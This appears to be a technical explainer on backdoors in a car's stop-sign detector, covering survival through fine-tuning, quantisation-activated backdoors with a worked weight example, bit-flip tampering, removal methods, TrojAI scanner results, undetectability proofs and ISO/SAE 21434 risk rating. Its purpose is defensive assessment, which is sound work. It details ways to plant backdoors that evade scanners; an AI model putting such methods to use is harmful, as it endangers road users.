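Here a is the signal that arrives through the weight, δ measures how the error would change if the receiving neuron's input were slightly larger, and η is the learning rate. Suppose one neuron responds only to yellow squares. Its signal a is zero on every clean picture, so Δw is zero for all the weights that carry its signal onward, however many clean pictures the developer uses. Many training programs also shrink every weight a little at each step, but with a learning rate of 0.0001 and a typical shrinkage setting of 0.01, 5,000 steps reduce these weights by only about 0.5%.

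*ATAAT* (2026) applies this reasoning to robot models and deliberately places the backdoor in weights that are idle during normal tasks. Zhou and colleagues found that fine-tuning changed the parts of a model that process images and language 100 to 1,000 times less than the parts that produce movements. A backdoor planted only in the stable parts kept a success rate of 95.3%, compared with 42.2% when it was spread over the whole model and 10.8% when it was planted in the fast-changing parts. The attacker can find the stable parts in advance by fine-tuning a copy of the model on a few tasks.

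Many backdoors fade during fine-tuning because few sit entirely in idle neurons. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions*, isolated the small part of the weight changes that carried a backdoor. The attack mostly stopped working with only that part in place, so it also depended on the surrounding weights, which fine-tuning changes.

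Fine-tuning is more likely to remove a backdoor when it changes the weights a lot, with many clean images and a high learning rate, but it may then also destroy the useful features of the pretrained model. Removal is also more likely if the clean data happen to contain the trigger with correct labels. For example, a hundred images of stop signs with yellow squares and correct bounding boxes would activate the trigger neuron and produce errors for training to correct. A developer who has recovered the trigger with a search such as Neural Cleanse can create such images deliberately.

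Training a new network from random weights removes anything hidden in the old ones, but it means giving up the purchased model. It can still fail if the new training data come from the old model. Liu and colleagues warn that a single poisoned video generator can produce many poisoned examples, which then contaminate models that were not exposed to the original attack. Distillation, as described earlier, usually does not transfer a backdoor to the new model, but it can.

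### Backdoors that appear after rounding

A car's computer often stores weights as 8-bit whole numbers to save memory and time, which is called quantisation. The software picks a step size for a group of weights, usually by dividing the largest absolute weight by 127, and rounds each weight to the nearest multiple of that step. If the largest is 1.27, the step is 0.01 and no weight moves by more than 0.005. An ordinary backdoor that works with a comfortable margin will probably survive such small changes. Coarser rounding, or pruning (deleting weights or neurons that seem unimportant), can weaken the backdoor but may also harm normal detection.

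Rounding a model's weights to compress it can also activate a backdoor. Suppose a yellow square activates 200 inputs of a neuron, each with a signal of 1, and the neuron makes the model miss a stop sign if the weighted sum exceeds 0.5. The attacker sets 100 of the weights to 0.0151 and the other 100 to −0.0149, so the sum is 0.02 and the backdoor stays inactive. Rounding to the nearest 0.01 changes the weights to 0.02 and −0.01, which raises the sum to 1 and activates the backdoor.

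| | Weight of the first 100 inputs | Weight of the other 100 | Sum when the yellow square is present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before rounding | 0.0151 | −0.0149 | 0.02 |
| After rounding to steps of 0.01 | 0.02 | −0.01 | 1.00 |

Some backdoors work only after a model's weights are rounded. For example, the original model might detect a sign that the rounded model misses. Researchers have built such backdoors since 2021, first in image classifiers and later in language models. One method is to plant an ordinary backdoor, then train the full-precision model to behave well while keeping every weight within the range that rounds to the same number. A scan of the full-precision model may find nothing, because the backdoor doesn't work there.

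This attack is more fragile than the others. If fine-tuning raises the largest weight in the example from 1.27 to 1.30, the step size becomes 0.0102. Both groups of weights then round to one step with opposite signs, so they sum to zero. An attacker who sells a backbone would struggle to predict the final step size. The danger is greater when a supplier delivers a finished detector in full precision and the carmaker only compresses it, especially if everyone uses the default settings of the chip maker's tools.

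The checks therefore have to cover the exact file that runs in the car. A developer who scans the full-precision detector, compresses it, and only repeats the accuracy test has not checked the deployed model for backdoors. If the carmaker uses three types of chip, it has three models to check, and each update creates new ones. Scanning a rounded model is less convenient because trigger searches rely on small changes in the picture causing small changes in the output, and rounding makes the output jump. Engineers can simulate the rounding in ordinary arithmetic for the search, but should confirm the result on the actual chip.

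An attacker could also tamper with the model after compression. *FlipVLA* (2026) shows how to add a backdoor to a finished robot model by flipping selected bits in its weights, without access to the training data or process. The robot then fails when a chosen object is in view and works normally otherwise. Flipping the top bit of an 8-bit weight, for example, can change it from 2 to −126. A signature check would detect changes to the stored file, but not changes made in memory after the check.

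### Removing a backdoor on purpose

Yang and colleagues compared several removal methods on two vision-language models, which describe pictures or answer questions about them. They planted six kinds of backdoor, all with digital triggers. The table shows how many of the six attacks each method reduced to a success rate below 10%.

| Method | What it does | LLaVA-1.5, describing pictures | Qwen3-VL, answering questions |
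|---|---|---|---|
| Clean fine-tuning | Trains further on clean examples | 0 of 6 | 5 of 6, with large losses of accuracy |
| Fine-pruning | Deletes neurons that stay idle on clean data, then fine-tunes | 3 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| ANP | Deletes neurons that react strongly to small disturbances | 1 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| CLP | Deletes channels that amplify signals unusually | 2 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| OrthoPurify | Removes suspicious directions from the weight changes | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

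After fine-tuning on clean data, five of the six attacks on LLaVA-1.5 still succeeded more than 83% of the time. On Qwen3-VL, fine-tuning nearly eliminated one attack but cut the model's score on ordinary questions from 83.6 to 8.7. Fine-pruning targets the idle neurons that fine-tuning misses, but its results varied across attacks without a clear pattern.

Yang and colleagues' own method, OrthoPurify, starts from the difference between the suspect weights W and the trusted weights W₀ from which somebody fine-tuned them:

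ΔW = W − W₀

The program also fine-tunes W₀ for eight steps on 64 clean examples to see in which directions ordinary training pushes the weights. It then compares the ten main directions of each set of changes. Most of them lie within 30 degrees of each other, but a backdoor typically adds a direction more than 70 degrees away. The program collects all directions beyond 50 degrees as the columns of a matrix D and removes them:

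W′ = W − ΔW·D·Dᵀ

This brought the success rate to zero in all the main tests, usually with little loss of quality. It also removed a backdoor from an image classifier built on a vision transformer, a network that processes a picture as a sequence of patches. Yang and colleagues then simulated an attacker who knows the method and trains the backdoor to stay close to the normal directions. The method still worked, but the defender had to lower the threshold to 20 degrees. When the attacker forced the backdoor closer to those directions, it stopped working even without the defense.

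The main obstacle for a carmaker is that the method requires W₀. If the truck model's makers fine-tuned a public backbone and disclose which one, the carmaker could download it and examine the difference. The method does not help if the backbone contained the backdoor when it was published, as in Zhou and colleagues' attack, because the "trusted" weights are then the poisoned ones. The main tests also used backdoors that make a model output a fixed sentence, so they provide little evidence about backdoors that make a model miss a stop sign.

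Other removal methods leave more of the backdoor in place. *LoRA-Patch* (2026) targets backdoors in adapters, the small add-on sets of weights that developers often train instead of a whole language model. In one comparison, 14.8% of triggered prompts still activated the backdoor after its method was applied, compared with 19.7% after pruning and 48.8% after fine-tuning. Reese and colleagues conclude from the TrojAI programme that removing a backdoor completely without harming normal performance is an unsolved problem, and that defenders can't be certain a treated model is clean.

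Researchers can measure these percentages because they planted the backdoors and know the triggers. A carmaker does not know the trigger, so it cannot measure whether removal worked on its own detector. It can, however, plant a yellow-square backdoor in a copy of the truck model, put the copy through its normal fine-tuning and compression, and count how many triggered signs the resulting model misses. The outcome depends heavily on which attack it tests. On the same robot model, a plain image patch had a success rate of 7.8% after clean fine-tuning, while a backdoor designed to survive fine-tuning had a success rate of 95.3%.

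## Whether a clean scan can support a safety claim

A carmaker may fine-tune the truck model, compress it, scan the final file with every method it can run, and find nothing. Its engineers will want to use this result as evidence of safety, since ISO/PAS 8800 calls for confidence that the detector has no unintended functionality. An assessor would first want to know how often such scans miss a backdoor.

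### The TrojAI tests

The most thorough answer comes from TrojAI, a US intelligence programme whose final report is dated 23 January 2026. The programme began in 2020 and ran in rounds, each covering one kind of model. For each round, the US standards institute NIST and its partners trained a batch of models and planted backdoors in about half. Reese and colleagues count 19,264 models in all.

The contractors who wrote the detectors included the chip designer Arm and the research institute SRI International, according to IARPA's *TrojAI*. They received part of each batch of models, labeled as clean or trojaned, then sent NIST a detector as a self-contained software package. NIST ran it on models the contractors had never seen, on machines cut off from the internet. Nobody could study the test models by hand, so the detector had to work like an automatic check on incoming goods.

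NIST first scored the detectors on the probabilities they reported. Many ranked the models well but reported inaccurate probabilities, and teams learned to avoid extreme values because the metric penalized confident mistakes heavily. A carmaker should therefore not copy a scanner's "2% probability of a backdoor" into a safety case. NIST later switched to ROC-AUC, which is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. A perfect detector scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5.

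| Round | Detectors in the average | Average ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic-sign classifiers, September 2022 | 96, from 6 teams | 0.92 |
| Object detectors, August 2022 | 70, from 10 teams | 0.91 |
| Object detectors, February 2023 | 10, from 1 team | 0.90 |
| Models that judge the tone of a text, April 2021 | 8, from 3 teams | 0.91 |
| Models that spot malicious PDF files, December 2022 | 120, from 10 teams | 0.95 |
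| Models that analyse Windows malware, August 2024 | 5, from 2 teams | 0.72 |
| Simulated vehicles that steer round obstacles, October 2024 | 8, from 4 teams | 0.95 |
| Language models, October 2024 | None good enough | Below 0.6 |

These averages overstate the field's performance because they exclude every detector below a quality threshold, normally a ROC-AUC of 0.85. For the Windows round, the analysts had to lower the threshold to 0.7 to have anything to average. The two rounds on object-detection models are closest to the stop-sign case. In the second, only one team had a detector that passed the threshold, and the best detectors of the next two teams averaged 0.76 and 0.72.

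The teams also had labelled practice models, which a carmaker would lack. For the February 2023 round, NIST gave them 121 object detectors, each labelled clean or backdoored. It provided fewer practice models in later rounds to make the test more realistic, and for the October 2024 language-model round it gave them only 11.

### Scores that don't carry over

A detector's score of 0.9 in one round did not reliably predict its score in the next. The analysts took the detectors from three rounds of image classifiers, held between August 2020 and February 2021, and ran each on the models from the other two. None of the December 2020 detectors did well on the February 2021 models, although the task was the same. Some teams had overfitted to the practice models. One team's early entries scored very well on these and badly on the hidden ones. The team later improved, and its February 2021 detectors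 also worked well on the August 2020 models. Overfitting can therefore be reduced, but a team needs new test models to notice it.

The detectors' accuracy also depended on how the model under test was trained. In the August 2022 round, they correctly judged 94% of the object-detection models trained for fewer than four passes through the data and 75% of the others. In several rounds, they were less accurate on models that distinguish few classes. For traffic signs, accuracy was 76% on models with fewer than 15 classes and 87% on models with more.

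These are correlations, and some of them reversed. In August 2022, scanners judged models more accurately when the models performed well on ordinary images. In February 2023, they did worse on object detectors that performed well on ordinary images, getting 79% right against 90% for the others. The analysts estimate that the settings in one round allowed about 900 million different models, of which they could examine about 300. A carmaker can't work out from such limited data how well a scanner will do on its own detector, so it has to measure this itself.

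Backdoors were harder to defend against in larger models. The largest TrojAI models had 9 billion parameters, and Reese and colleagues think that defences are not keeping up with models that have tens or hundreds of billions. They also found that a large network doing a simple job has plenty of spare capacity in which to hide a backdoor. This is a concern for anyone who adapts a large general-purpose backbone to a narrow task such as detecting stop signs.

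A scanner's accuracy can depend heavily on the kind of backdoor. *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* reports an average accuracy of about 96% for its own scanner on attacks that affect a whole scene. ODSCAN, an older scanner for object detectors, scored exactly 50% on the same attacks in every setting, no better than guessing.

An attacker may also settle for a less reliable trigger. Most TrojAI backdoors worked nearly every time, so the analysts tried some that worked less often. On models that answer questions about a text, detectors typically lost less than 0.05 of ROC-AUC. Four teams had perfect scores on the original 12 language models in the test, but one of them dropped to roughly the level of guessing on 12 language models with weaker backdoors. Twelve models is a very small sample, but the drop is still a reason to doubt a perfect score.

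### Clean models with triggers of their own

False alarms troubled the programme throughout, partly because clean models can have weaknesses that look like backdoors. Reese and colleagues call these "natural Trojans". A model that sorts aerial photographs might learn to treat a football pitch as a sign of a school. An army could then fool the model by building a pitch on its base, even though nobody had tampered with the model.

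The test team looked for such weaknesses in the traffic-sign classifiers by optimising patches to make each model misread a sign. The patches covered 5–15% of the sign, to imitate the planted triggers. In poisoned models, the search often found the planted trigger itself. Excluding those cases, patches worked about equally well on clean and poisoned models. According to the report, natural patches of this kind succeeded at most 80% of the time, whereas planted triggers almost always worked. The team concluded that natural weaknesses differ in kind from planted triggers and had not distorted the programme's scores.

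This is more reassuring for the programme than for a carmaker. A scanner that looks for a small patch with a strong effect has to set a success-rate threshold somewhere between 80% and 100%, so it would miss an attacker's trigger that works 75% of the time.

The clean models that many detectors wrongly flagged as compromised had often gone through more adversarial training, in which developers train a model on deliberately altered inputs to make it robust. The pattern did not hold in every round, and the analysts did not establish a cause. If the pattern is real, developers who do more to make their models robust will get more false alarms.

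Ordinary training choices can have the same effect. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a scanner whose false-alarm rate had been measured on models that all shared a training recipe. When the authors tested it on six clean models from a run with varied settings, it flagged two, both trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. Rescaling the weight changes to a typical size removed both false alarms, and the scanner still found every backdoored model in that run. But the authors could make this correction only because they knew which models were clean.

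### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that better engineering cannot fix every problem with scanning, though it might fix those described so far. They call a backdoor undetectable if no efficient program can tell the backdoored model from an honestly trained one, where "efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. The proof comes in two forms, depending on what the tester can see.

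In the black-box form, the tester can feed inputs to the model and read the outputs, but cannot look inside. An attacker can put an undetectable backdoor in any model, however it was trained, assuming only that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and nearly all cryptography depends on them. The attacker adds a small circuit that treats part of each input, such as the last digits of some pixel values, as a digital signature on the rest. If the signature is valid, the circuit overrides the model's answer. A tester without the private key would have to forge a signature to trigger the backdoor.

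Even a tester who reads all the weights can't find an input on which the backdoored model and the original differ. The tester might notice the extra circuit, however, because Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide it.

The white-box form is stronger, since the tester gets the full description of the network and the training data. It also covers far fewer models. The main proof applies to classifiers with a single hidden layer whose weights the trainer draws at random and never adjusts:

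h(x) = sign( Σ wᵢ · cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ)) )

Here x is the input, the gᵢ and bᵢ are the random numbers, and training adjusts only the output weights wᵢ. An honest trainer draws each gᵢ from a normal distribution. The attacker picks a secret vector s and draws each gᵢ so that gᵢ·s is close to a whole number plus a half. Adding s to any input then shifts every cosine by about half a period, which flips the sign of each cosine and therefore the answer. Distinguishing the attacker's gᵢ from honest ones is as hard as certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), which the proof assumes are infeasible to solve. A similar construction for another type of one-layer network needs a different assumption.

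The attacker in this construction runs the agreed code on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers, so the signed training record that supporters of the first view want would show no sign of tampering. To rule out this attack, the buyer would have to supply the random numbers or obtain proof that they were random.

### How far the theorems reach

*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that the white-box proof avoids the difficulty of real networks, where a signal passes through many trained layers. Several papers published after the proof try to go further. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends white-box undetectability to larger networks with a technique that scrambles a program while preserving what it does. The technique is far too slow for practical use, and even models without a backdoor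 must contain scrambled parts.

*Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) reports that defences which examine the weights failed against its backdoor in experiments on modern networks. It gives a proof only for an idealised setting. A full proof would need a mathematical description of trained weights, which nobody has.

*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) contains the strongest new theorem. Its backdoored and honest models have almost the same probability distribution, so even a tester with unlimited computing power could hardly tell them apart. Anyone who knows a secret vector can add it to any input while leaving the backdoored model's output almost unchanged. The usual backdoor does the reverse, using a small change to the input to cause a large change in the output. An attacker with the vector could make the model treat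 an altered image as the original when it should register a large difference. The proof covers deep networks, but only those whose first layer has frozen random weights and whose later layers don't stretch or shrink differences too much.

Bogdanov and colleagues also report that someone without the key to the 2022 white-box backdoor can find inputs that fool the model at least as well as the backdoor does. The backdoor is still undetectable, but the key gives its holder less of an advantage than it seemed to.

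None of these proofs covers an ordinary stop-sign detector, whose developers train every layer. The triggers are also precise digital changes to an input. An attacker placing a sticker on a sign cannot control the last digits of pixel values, because the camera, the light and the distance all alter them. The theorems therefore do not show that a yellow-square backdoor is undetectable, but they do refute the claim that a scanner could find every backdoor.

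*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, October 2026) gives a more encouraging result about dishonest labelling, where attackers can influence a model only through the labels of its training data. To plant a trigger rule this way, the attacker needs a training procedure that learns the rule from labelled examples. A defender with equally many examples can run the same procedure and learn the rule too, so the attacker cannot plant a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn.

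Kaneko distinguishes recovering a rule from noticing that a backdoor exists. To recover the rule, the defender needs examples of inputs that do and don't set off the backdoor, and a carmaker has none before the first attack. After an attack, if investigators had collected enough pictures of signs that the cars missed, they could use the result to work out which other stickers would have the same effect.

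### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Even if a backdoor is undetectable, a buyer can try to make it harmless. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest adding random noise to each input, running the model several times and averaging the answers. Small changes to the input then have little effect, whether or not an attacker made them. But the noise has to be larger than the trigger, and more noise makes the answers worse. The method may work well against a few altered pixel values, but noise strong enough to hide a bright yellow square would probably hide much of the stop sign too. An attacker who knows the noise level can also choose a larger trigger.

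*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) presents a more ambitious method. The defender only queries the suspect model and needs no access to its weights. One version provably removes every backdoor, provided the correct answers nearly follow a function made up mostly of a few simple wave-like patterns. Another version needs fewer resources but protects only the inputs that matter to the user. Unlike scanners, these methods offer proven guarantees, but there is no reason to think that "contains a stop sign" is a function of the required kind.

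### What a clean result is worth

Suppose that 1% of the models a carmaker considers contain a backdoor, and that its scanner detects 90% of those but raises a false alarm on 10% of clean models. The assumed scanner rates match a ROC-AUC of about 0.9, as in the better TrojAI rounds. The 1% is a guess, and supporters of the fourth view would say it is much too high.

Out of 10,000 such models, 100 have a backdoor. The scanner flags 90 of them and passes 10. It also passes 8,910 of the 9,900 clean models. Of the 8,920 models that pass, 10 have a backdoor, which is 0.11%. In general, with a prior probability p, a detection rate d and a false-alarm rate f,

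P(backdoor | clean scan) = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

The clean scan has reduced the chance of a backdoor about ninefold, and it would do nearly the same for any small prior. If one model in 10,000 had a backdoor to begin with, a clean scan would reduce the chance to about one in 90,000. Most alarms in the example are false, since 990 of the 1,080 models the scanner flags are clean.

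The analysis so far assumes that the attacker doesn't know about the scanner. But many scanners are public, and an attacker can train several backdoored models, scan each one, and release one that passes. NIST built its test models before the teams wrote their detectors, so the TrojAI scores don't measure how well a detector works against an attacker who can adapt to it. The next table keeps the 1% prior and the 10% false-alarm rate and changes only the detection rate.

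| Assumed detection rate | When it might apply | Chance of a backdoor after a clean scan |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | No attacker knows the scanner | 0.11% |
| 45% | Half the attackers test against it first | 0.61% |
| 20% | A weak scanner, with a ROC-AUC of about 0.55 | 0.89% |
| 10% | The scanner is guessing | 1.00% |
| 0% | Every attacker tests against it first | 1.11% |

In the last row, a clean scan slightly raises the probability of a backdoor, because the scanner removes only clean models from the pool.

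A carmaker can make the attacker's job harder by keeping its scanner's settings secret or by using several scanners. Two scanners that each detect 90%, with unrelated errors, would reduce the chance that a model passing both has a backdoor to 0.012%, but they would also reject 19% of clean models. Their errors are probably related, since two scanners that both look for small patches will both miss a large one. Mixing different methods seems to help. In TrojAI, combinations of detectors from several teams beat combinations from a single team.

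### A number that does not fit the safety case

Safety engineers are used to small probabilities, but ISO 26262 has no numerical target for sabotage against which to compare the 0.11%. The standard does set numerical targets for random hardware faults. At ASIL D, for example, these faults should lead to a dangerous failure less than once in 100 million hours of operation. For design mistakes, it prescribes working methods instead.

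A worn-out capacitor fails in one car at a time, at a rate that engineers can measure. A backdoor is in all the million cars with the same weights or in none of them, and 0.11% is how strongly somebody should believe that it is in all of them. To turn that into an hourly rate, an engineer would have to multiply it by how often a car meets a sign with the trigger. The result would stay below the ASIL D figure only if a car met such a sign less than once in about 110,000 hours of driving. The attacker decides how often that happens, and can put all the stickers in one town.

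### Filter, support or main evidence

Scanning is easiest to justify as a filter. A carmaker scans every backbone it might download and looks more closely at any that the scanner flags, but makes no claim about the models that pass. If it considers ten models a year, it can expect about one false alarm at the assumed rate, which it can resolve by asking the supplier for records or choosing another model. The filter stops careless attackers with little extra work.

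A scan can also support a safety argument that would hold up without it. The carmaker might rely on signed records for the data and a second, map-based channel, and add the scan as a further reason to trust the detector. If an assessor rejects the scan, the argument is weaker but still holds.

A clean scan is inadequate as the main evidence that a detector has no backdoor, and nothing in the research suggests that this will change soon. Goldwasser and colleagues write that anyone who uses a classifier from an untrusted trainer must assume the risk of a backdoor. Reese and colleagues recommend a dedicated testing team or a certification body, but they insist that no single safeguard is sufficient. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* objects to comparing the inspection of weights with code review, because a reviewer can read a line of code and see what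 it does, but there is no generally valid way to infer a behaviour from a suspicious pattern in the weights. The paper treats open weights as a help to investigators but not as proof that a model is benign.

These are all researchers, and no standards body or assessment firm seems to have published a rule on how much weight to give a clean scan. For now, each carmaker therefore has to negotiate this with its own assessor.

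### Two claims and their objections

A claim that the evidence can bear might read as follows, with invented figures:

> The file with this digest is the one that runs in the car. Our scanner searched it for patches that cover up to 3% of a stop sign and hide the sign from the detector, and found none. With the same settings, the scanner found all 29 backdoors of this kind that our staff had planted in copies of the detector, and it flagged 3 of 30 clean copies. The safety argument does not depend on this result.

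The test uses 29 planted backdoors because a scanner that detected only 90% of such backdoors would find all 29 less than 5% of the time (0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047). Finding all 29 therefore supports a detection rate of at least 90%, with 95% confidence, for backdoors like the planted ones.

An assessor would still ask who chose the planted triggers and whether that person knew how the scanner works. One remedy, suggested by TrojAI's use of hidden test models, is to have one group plant the backdoors and another run the scanner. The assessor would also ask whether the 30 clean copies included models trained with other settings, since a change of learning rate alone can cause false alarms. Finally, the team may have run the scanner before, received an alarm, and adjusted the settings until it went away. A list of all earlier runs would show whether this happened.

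The team also can't replace the 29 planted backdoors with ordinary software tests. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) notes that testing its own scanner's code can confirm that each branch works as specified, but does not establish how many backdoors the scanner finds. The scanner also rates some clean models "suspicious" instead of "clean" because it finds oddities that it can't connect to any harmful action. This is sensible for a safety case.

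The hardest question is whether to keep the 3% size limit. A sticker that small won't work from far away, so a serious attacker would use a larger one. But if the team raises the limit to 10%, the scanner will find patches that nobody planted, because TrojAI's testers could also fool clean models with patches in that range.

The claim that the evidence cannot bear is much shorter:

> The scan found no backdoor, so the probability that the detector contains one is below 0.2%.

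The assessor can ask where the prior came from, and the team has no good answer. The detection rate comes from other people's models, assumes an attacker who didn't test against the scanner, and covers only triggers the scanner looks for. A network that has learned from the red advertising boards to ignore octagons with yellow squares might pass, depending on how the team set up the search. Replacing "below 0.2%" with "very low" would make the sentence vaguer but no better supported.

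Scans may be more useful for supporting a different claim, about how the detector behaves. Suppose the wider search finds a patch that hides stop signs in 70% of pictures. The team can't tell whether somebody planted the weakness or the network picked it up by accident, but the danger to a driver is the same. The team can treat it as a performance hazard under ISO 21448, retrain the detector on correctly labelled pictures of signs with that patch, and search again. They can then claim, "We searched for small patches that hide stop signs, and removed the ones we found," and an assessor can check this by sticking the patches on a sign.

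## Rating the risk of poisoning under ISO/SAE 21434

Nobody knows how many of the available models contain a backdoor, but a carmaker still has to decide how much protection the stop-sign detector needs. It does so with a threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA), the procedure in *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* (ISO/SAE 21434, 2021).

In a TARA, engineers rate how easily somebody could carry out an attack and combine this with the harm it would do. They do not estimate how many people will try, so the fourth view's argument that hardly anyone would bother does not directly affect the result.

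### From assets to a risk value

Engineers start by listing assets, the things whose integrity, confidentiality or availability is worth protecting, such as the labels of the training images. A damage scenario describes the harm to road users if an asset loses one of these properties. In this example, the car drives past a stop sign without slowing and hits a vehicle crossing the junction. A threat scenario gives the asset, the property it loses and the cause. Here, somebody removes bounding boxes from the labels, so the labels lose their integrity and the detector learns to ignore signs with a yellow square.

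Engineers next rate the impact of the damage scenario as severe, major, moderate or negligible, separately for safety, finances, operation and privacy. They must derive the safety rating from ISO 26262. A side collision at a junction can kill, so its safety impact is severe. These four ratings cover only harm to road users. An extortionist who films the car ignoring a sign and forces a recall mainly hurts the carmaker, and the analysis includes the carmaker's losses only if the company adds a category for them. The standard allows this, as Breier and Hou (2026) point out in *Automotive Hardware Attacks*.

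Engineers then work out attack paths, the sequences of actions that would bring about the threat scenario, and rate the feasibility of each as very low, low, medium or high. If several paths lead to the same threat scenario, the standard gives the example of using the highest rating. Impact and feasibility determine a risk value from 1 to 5. In the example matrix, a severe impact gives 2, 3, 4 or 5 as feasibility rises from very low to high.

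Finally, the company chooses how to treat the risk. It can avoid the risk, for instance by labelling all images itself, reduce it with controls such as two-person approval, share it through a contract or insurance, or retain it. A company that shares a risk, or retains it based on an assumption, must record this as a cybersecurity claim.

A company may skip the standard's requirements on the cybersecurity concept, product development and validation for a threat scenario with a risk value of 1. An analyst who rated the impact of the missed sign as major instead of severe and the feasibility as very low would arrive at that value.

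### A condition of vehicle approval

UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) requires a manufacturer to have a certificate for its cybersecurity management system, valid for up to three years, and to do an exhaustive risk assessment for each vehicle type. The approval authority must refuse a vehicle type if the manufacturer did not do the assessment or left out threats from the regulation's annex. The EU has applied these rules to new vehicle types since July 2022 and to existing ones since July 2024, according to *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, a guide from VCA, the UK approval authority. VCA describes the approach as audit-based, with inspectors examining the management system and interviewing staff. The regulation does not prescribe ISO/SAE 21434, but mentions it in a footnote as an example of what assessors should know.

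The annex does not mention training data. Its closest entries are staff abusing their privileges on back-end servers, theft of a software provider's cryptographic keys, parts or supplies engineered to enable an attack, and software manipulated before it enters an update process that works properly. The last fits a backdoored detector almost exactly, but its listed remedy, a secure update procedure, would deliver the backdoored weights intact.

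An authority could still ask about the labels, because manufacturers must consider "any other relevant risk", replace listed remedies that are insufficient, and verify information from their supply chain. They must also equip vehicles to provide data for analysing attacks. For a backdoor, the useful data would be camera images of signs the car missed, since its network traffic would look normal.

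### The assets behind the detector

An analysis at vehicle level usually covers the camera, its computer, the network and perhaps the weights file. ISO/SAE 21434 applies only to systems in series-production vehicles and their components. Engineers may consider outside systems, such as back-end servers or a labelling firm's server, but these are not in scope. The supplier analyses them only if it and the customer agree that it should. Under the standard, the two companies divide the cybersecurity work in an interface agreement, which is the subject of *Automotive Cyber Security*, a recommendation from the German car industry association (VDA).

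A few requirements apply to the development environment. Companies must manage tools that can influence a component's cybersecurity, which should include the labelling tool and the training software. The standard also recommends protecting work products from unauthorised changes, for example on a secure file server. But it defines work products as the results of cybersecurity activities, such as the TARA, so on a strict reading the recommendation covers the risk report on the dataset but not the dataset itself.

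For an off-the-shelf component, the integrator must gather the documentation and do any missing cybersecurity work itself. Packt's *Acquisition and integration of supplier components*, a chapter of a practitioners' handbook, warns that the integrator inherits the component's risks. Off-the-shelf components are those a company can use without modification, so the category fits a frozen backbone better than a fine-tuned one. Changing the weights requires a reuse analysis of how the modification affects security. If the original was not developed under the standard, engineers can rely on the existing documentation and a written rationale. This requirement is loose, because a model card may contain almost nothing about security.

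The carmaker can close the gap by including the development pipeline in the analysis. *Development-time threats*, guidance from the non-profit security organisation OWASP, recommends adding training data, test data and model parameters to a company's existing list of protected assets. For the stop-sign detector, the list might look like this.

| Asset | Property to protect | Example of a threat |
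|---|---|---|
| Raw recordings | Integrity | A camera crew stages scenes with the red advertising board |
| Labels | Integrity | An annotator leaves out boxes around signs with a yellow square |
| Dataset index (the list of files in a training run) | Integrity | Somebody replaces a reviewed batch with an earlier, unreviewed one |
| Backbone | Integrity | Its publisher plants a backdoor before release |
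| Training code | Integrity | An engineer adds a line that discards certain boxes |
| Checkpoints | Integrity | An intruder edits the weights before anyone signs them |
| Signing keys | Confidentiality | A thief signs an altered model in the company's name |

OWASP also recommends storing such assets in separate areas, each open only to the people who need it. Annotators then could not edit the dataset index, and engineers who write training code could read the labels but not change them.

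### Two attack paths in points

The standard offers three example methods for rating feasibility. In the most detailed, the attack-potential method, engineers assign points for five things an attacker needs. Breier and Hou list the example values.

| Factor | Levels and points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to a day 0, a week 1, a month 4, six months 17, longer 19 |
| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, multiple experts 8 |
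| Knowledge of the component | Public 0, restricted 3, confidential 7, strictly confidential 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, multiple bespoke 9 |

A sum of up to 13 means high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low. Elapsed time covers finding the weakness, developing the attack and carrying it out.

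Suppose an employee of the labelling firm wants to plant the yellow-square backdoor. They need some technical understanding (proficient) and the labelling instructions, which circulate only between the carmaker and its suppliers (restricted). They log in every working day (easy) and use an ordinary computer (standard). The points for time depend on whether they already know a method that works. The attack might take a month of normal labelling if they do, or three months if they first have to train detectors at home to learn how many boxes to leave out.

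On the other attack path, an attacker publishes a poisoned backbone. If it doesn't matter which carmaker downloads it, the attacker needs no inside information and can work on their own model for as long as they like. To reach a particular carmaker, the attacker has to find out which backbone it uses and get the poisoned version into its project.

| | Employee with a recipe | Employee without one | Backbone, any carmaker | Backbone, one chosen carmaker |
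|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 4 | 17 | 4 | 17 |
| Expertise | 3 | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| Knowledge | 3 | 3 | 0 | 7 |
| Window | 1 | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| Equipment | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | 11 | 24 | 10 | 40 |
| Feasibility | High | Low | High | Very low |
| Risk value | 5 | 3 | 5 | 2 |

All of these scores are judgements, and an analyst could defend others. If the attack needs hundreds of missing boxes and therefore a reviewer's rights, the window might be moderate, which raises the first sum to 14 and lowers the rating to medium. If rented graphics processors count as specialised equipment, the third sum also becomes 14. The employee's risk value drops from 5 to 3 if the attack takes three months instead of one, and nobody can tell from published evidence which is right.

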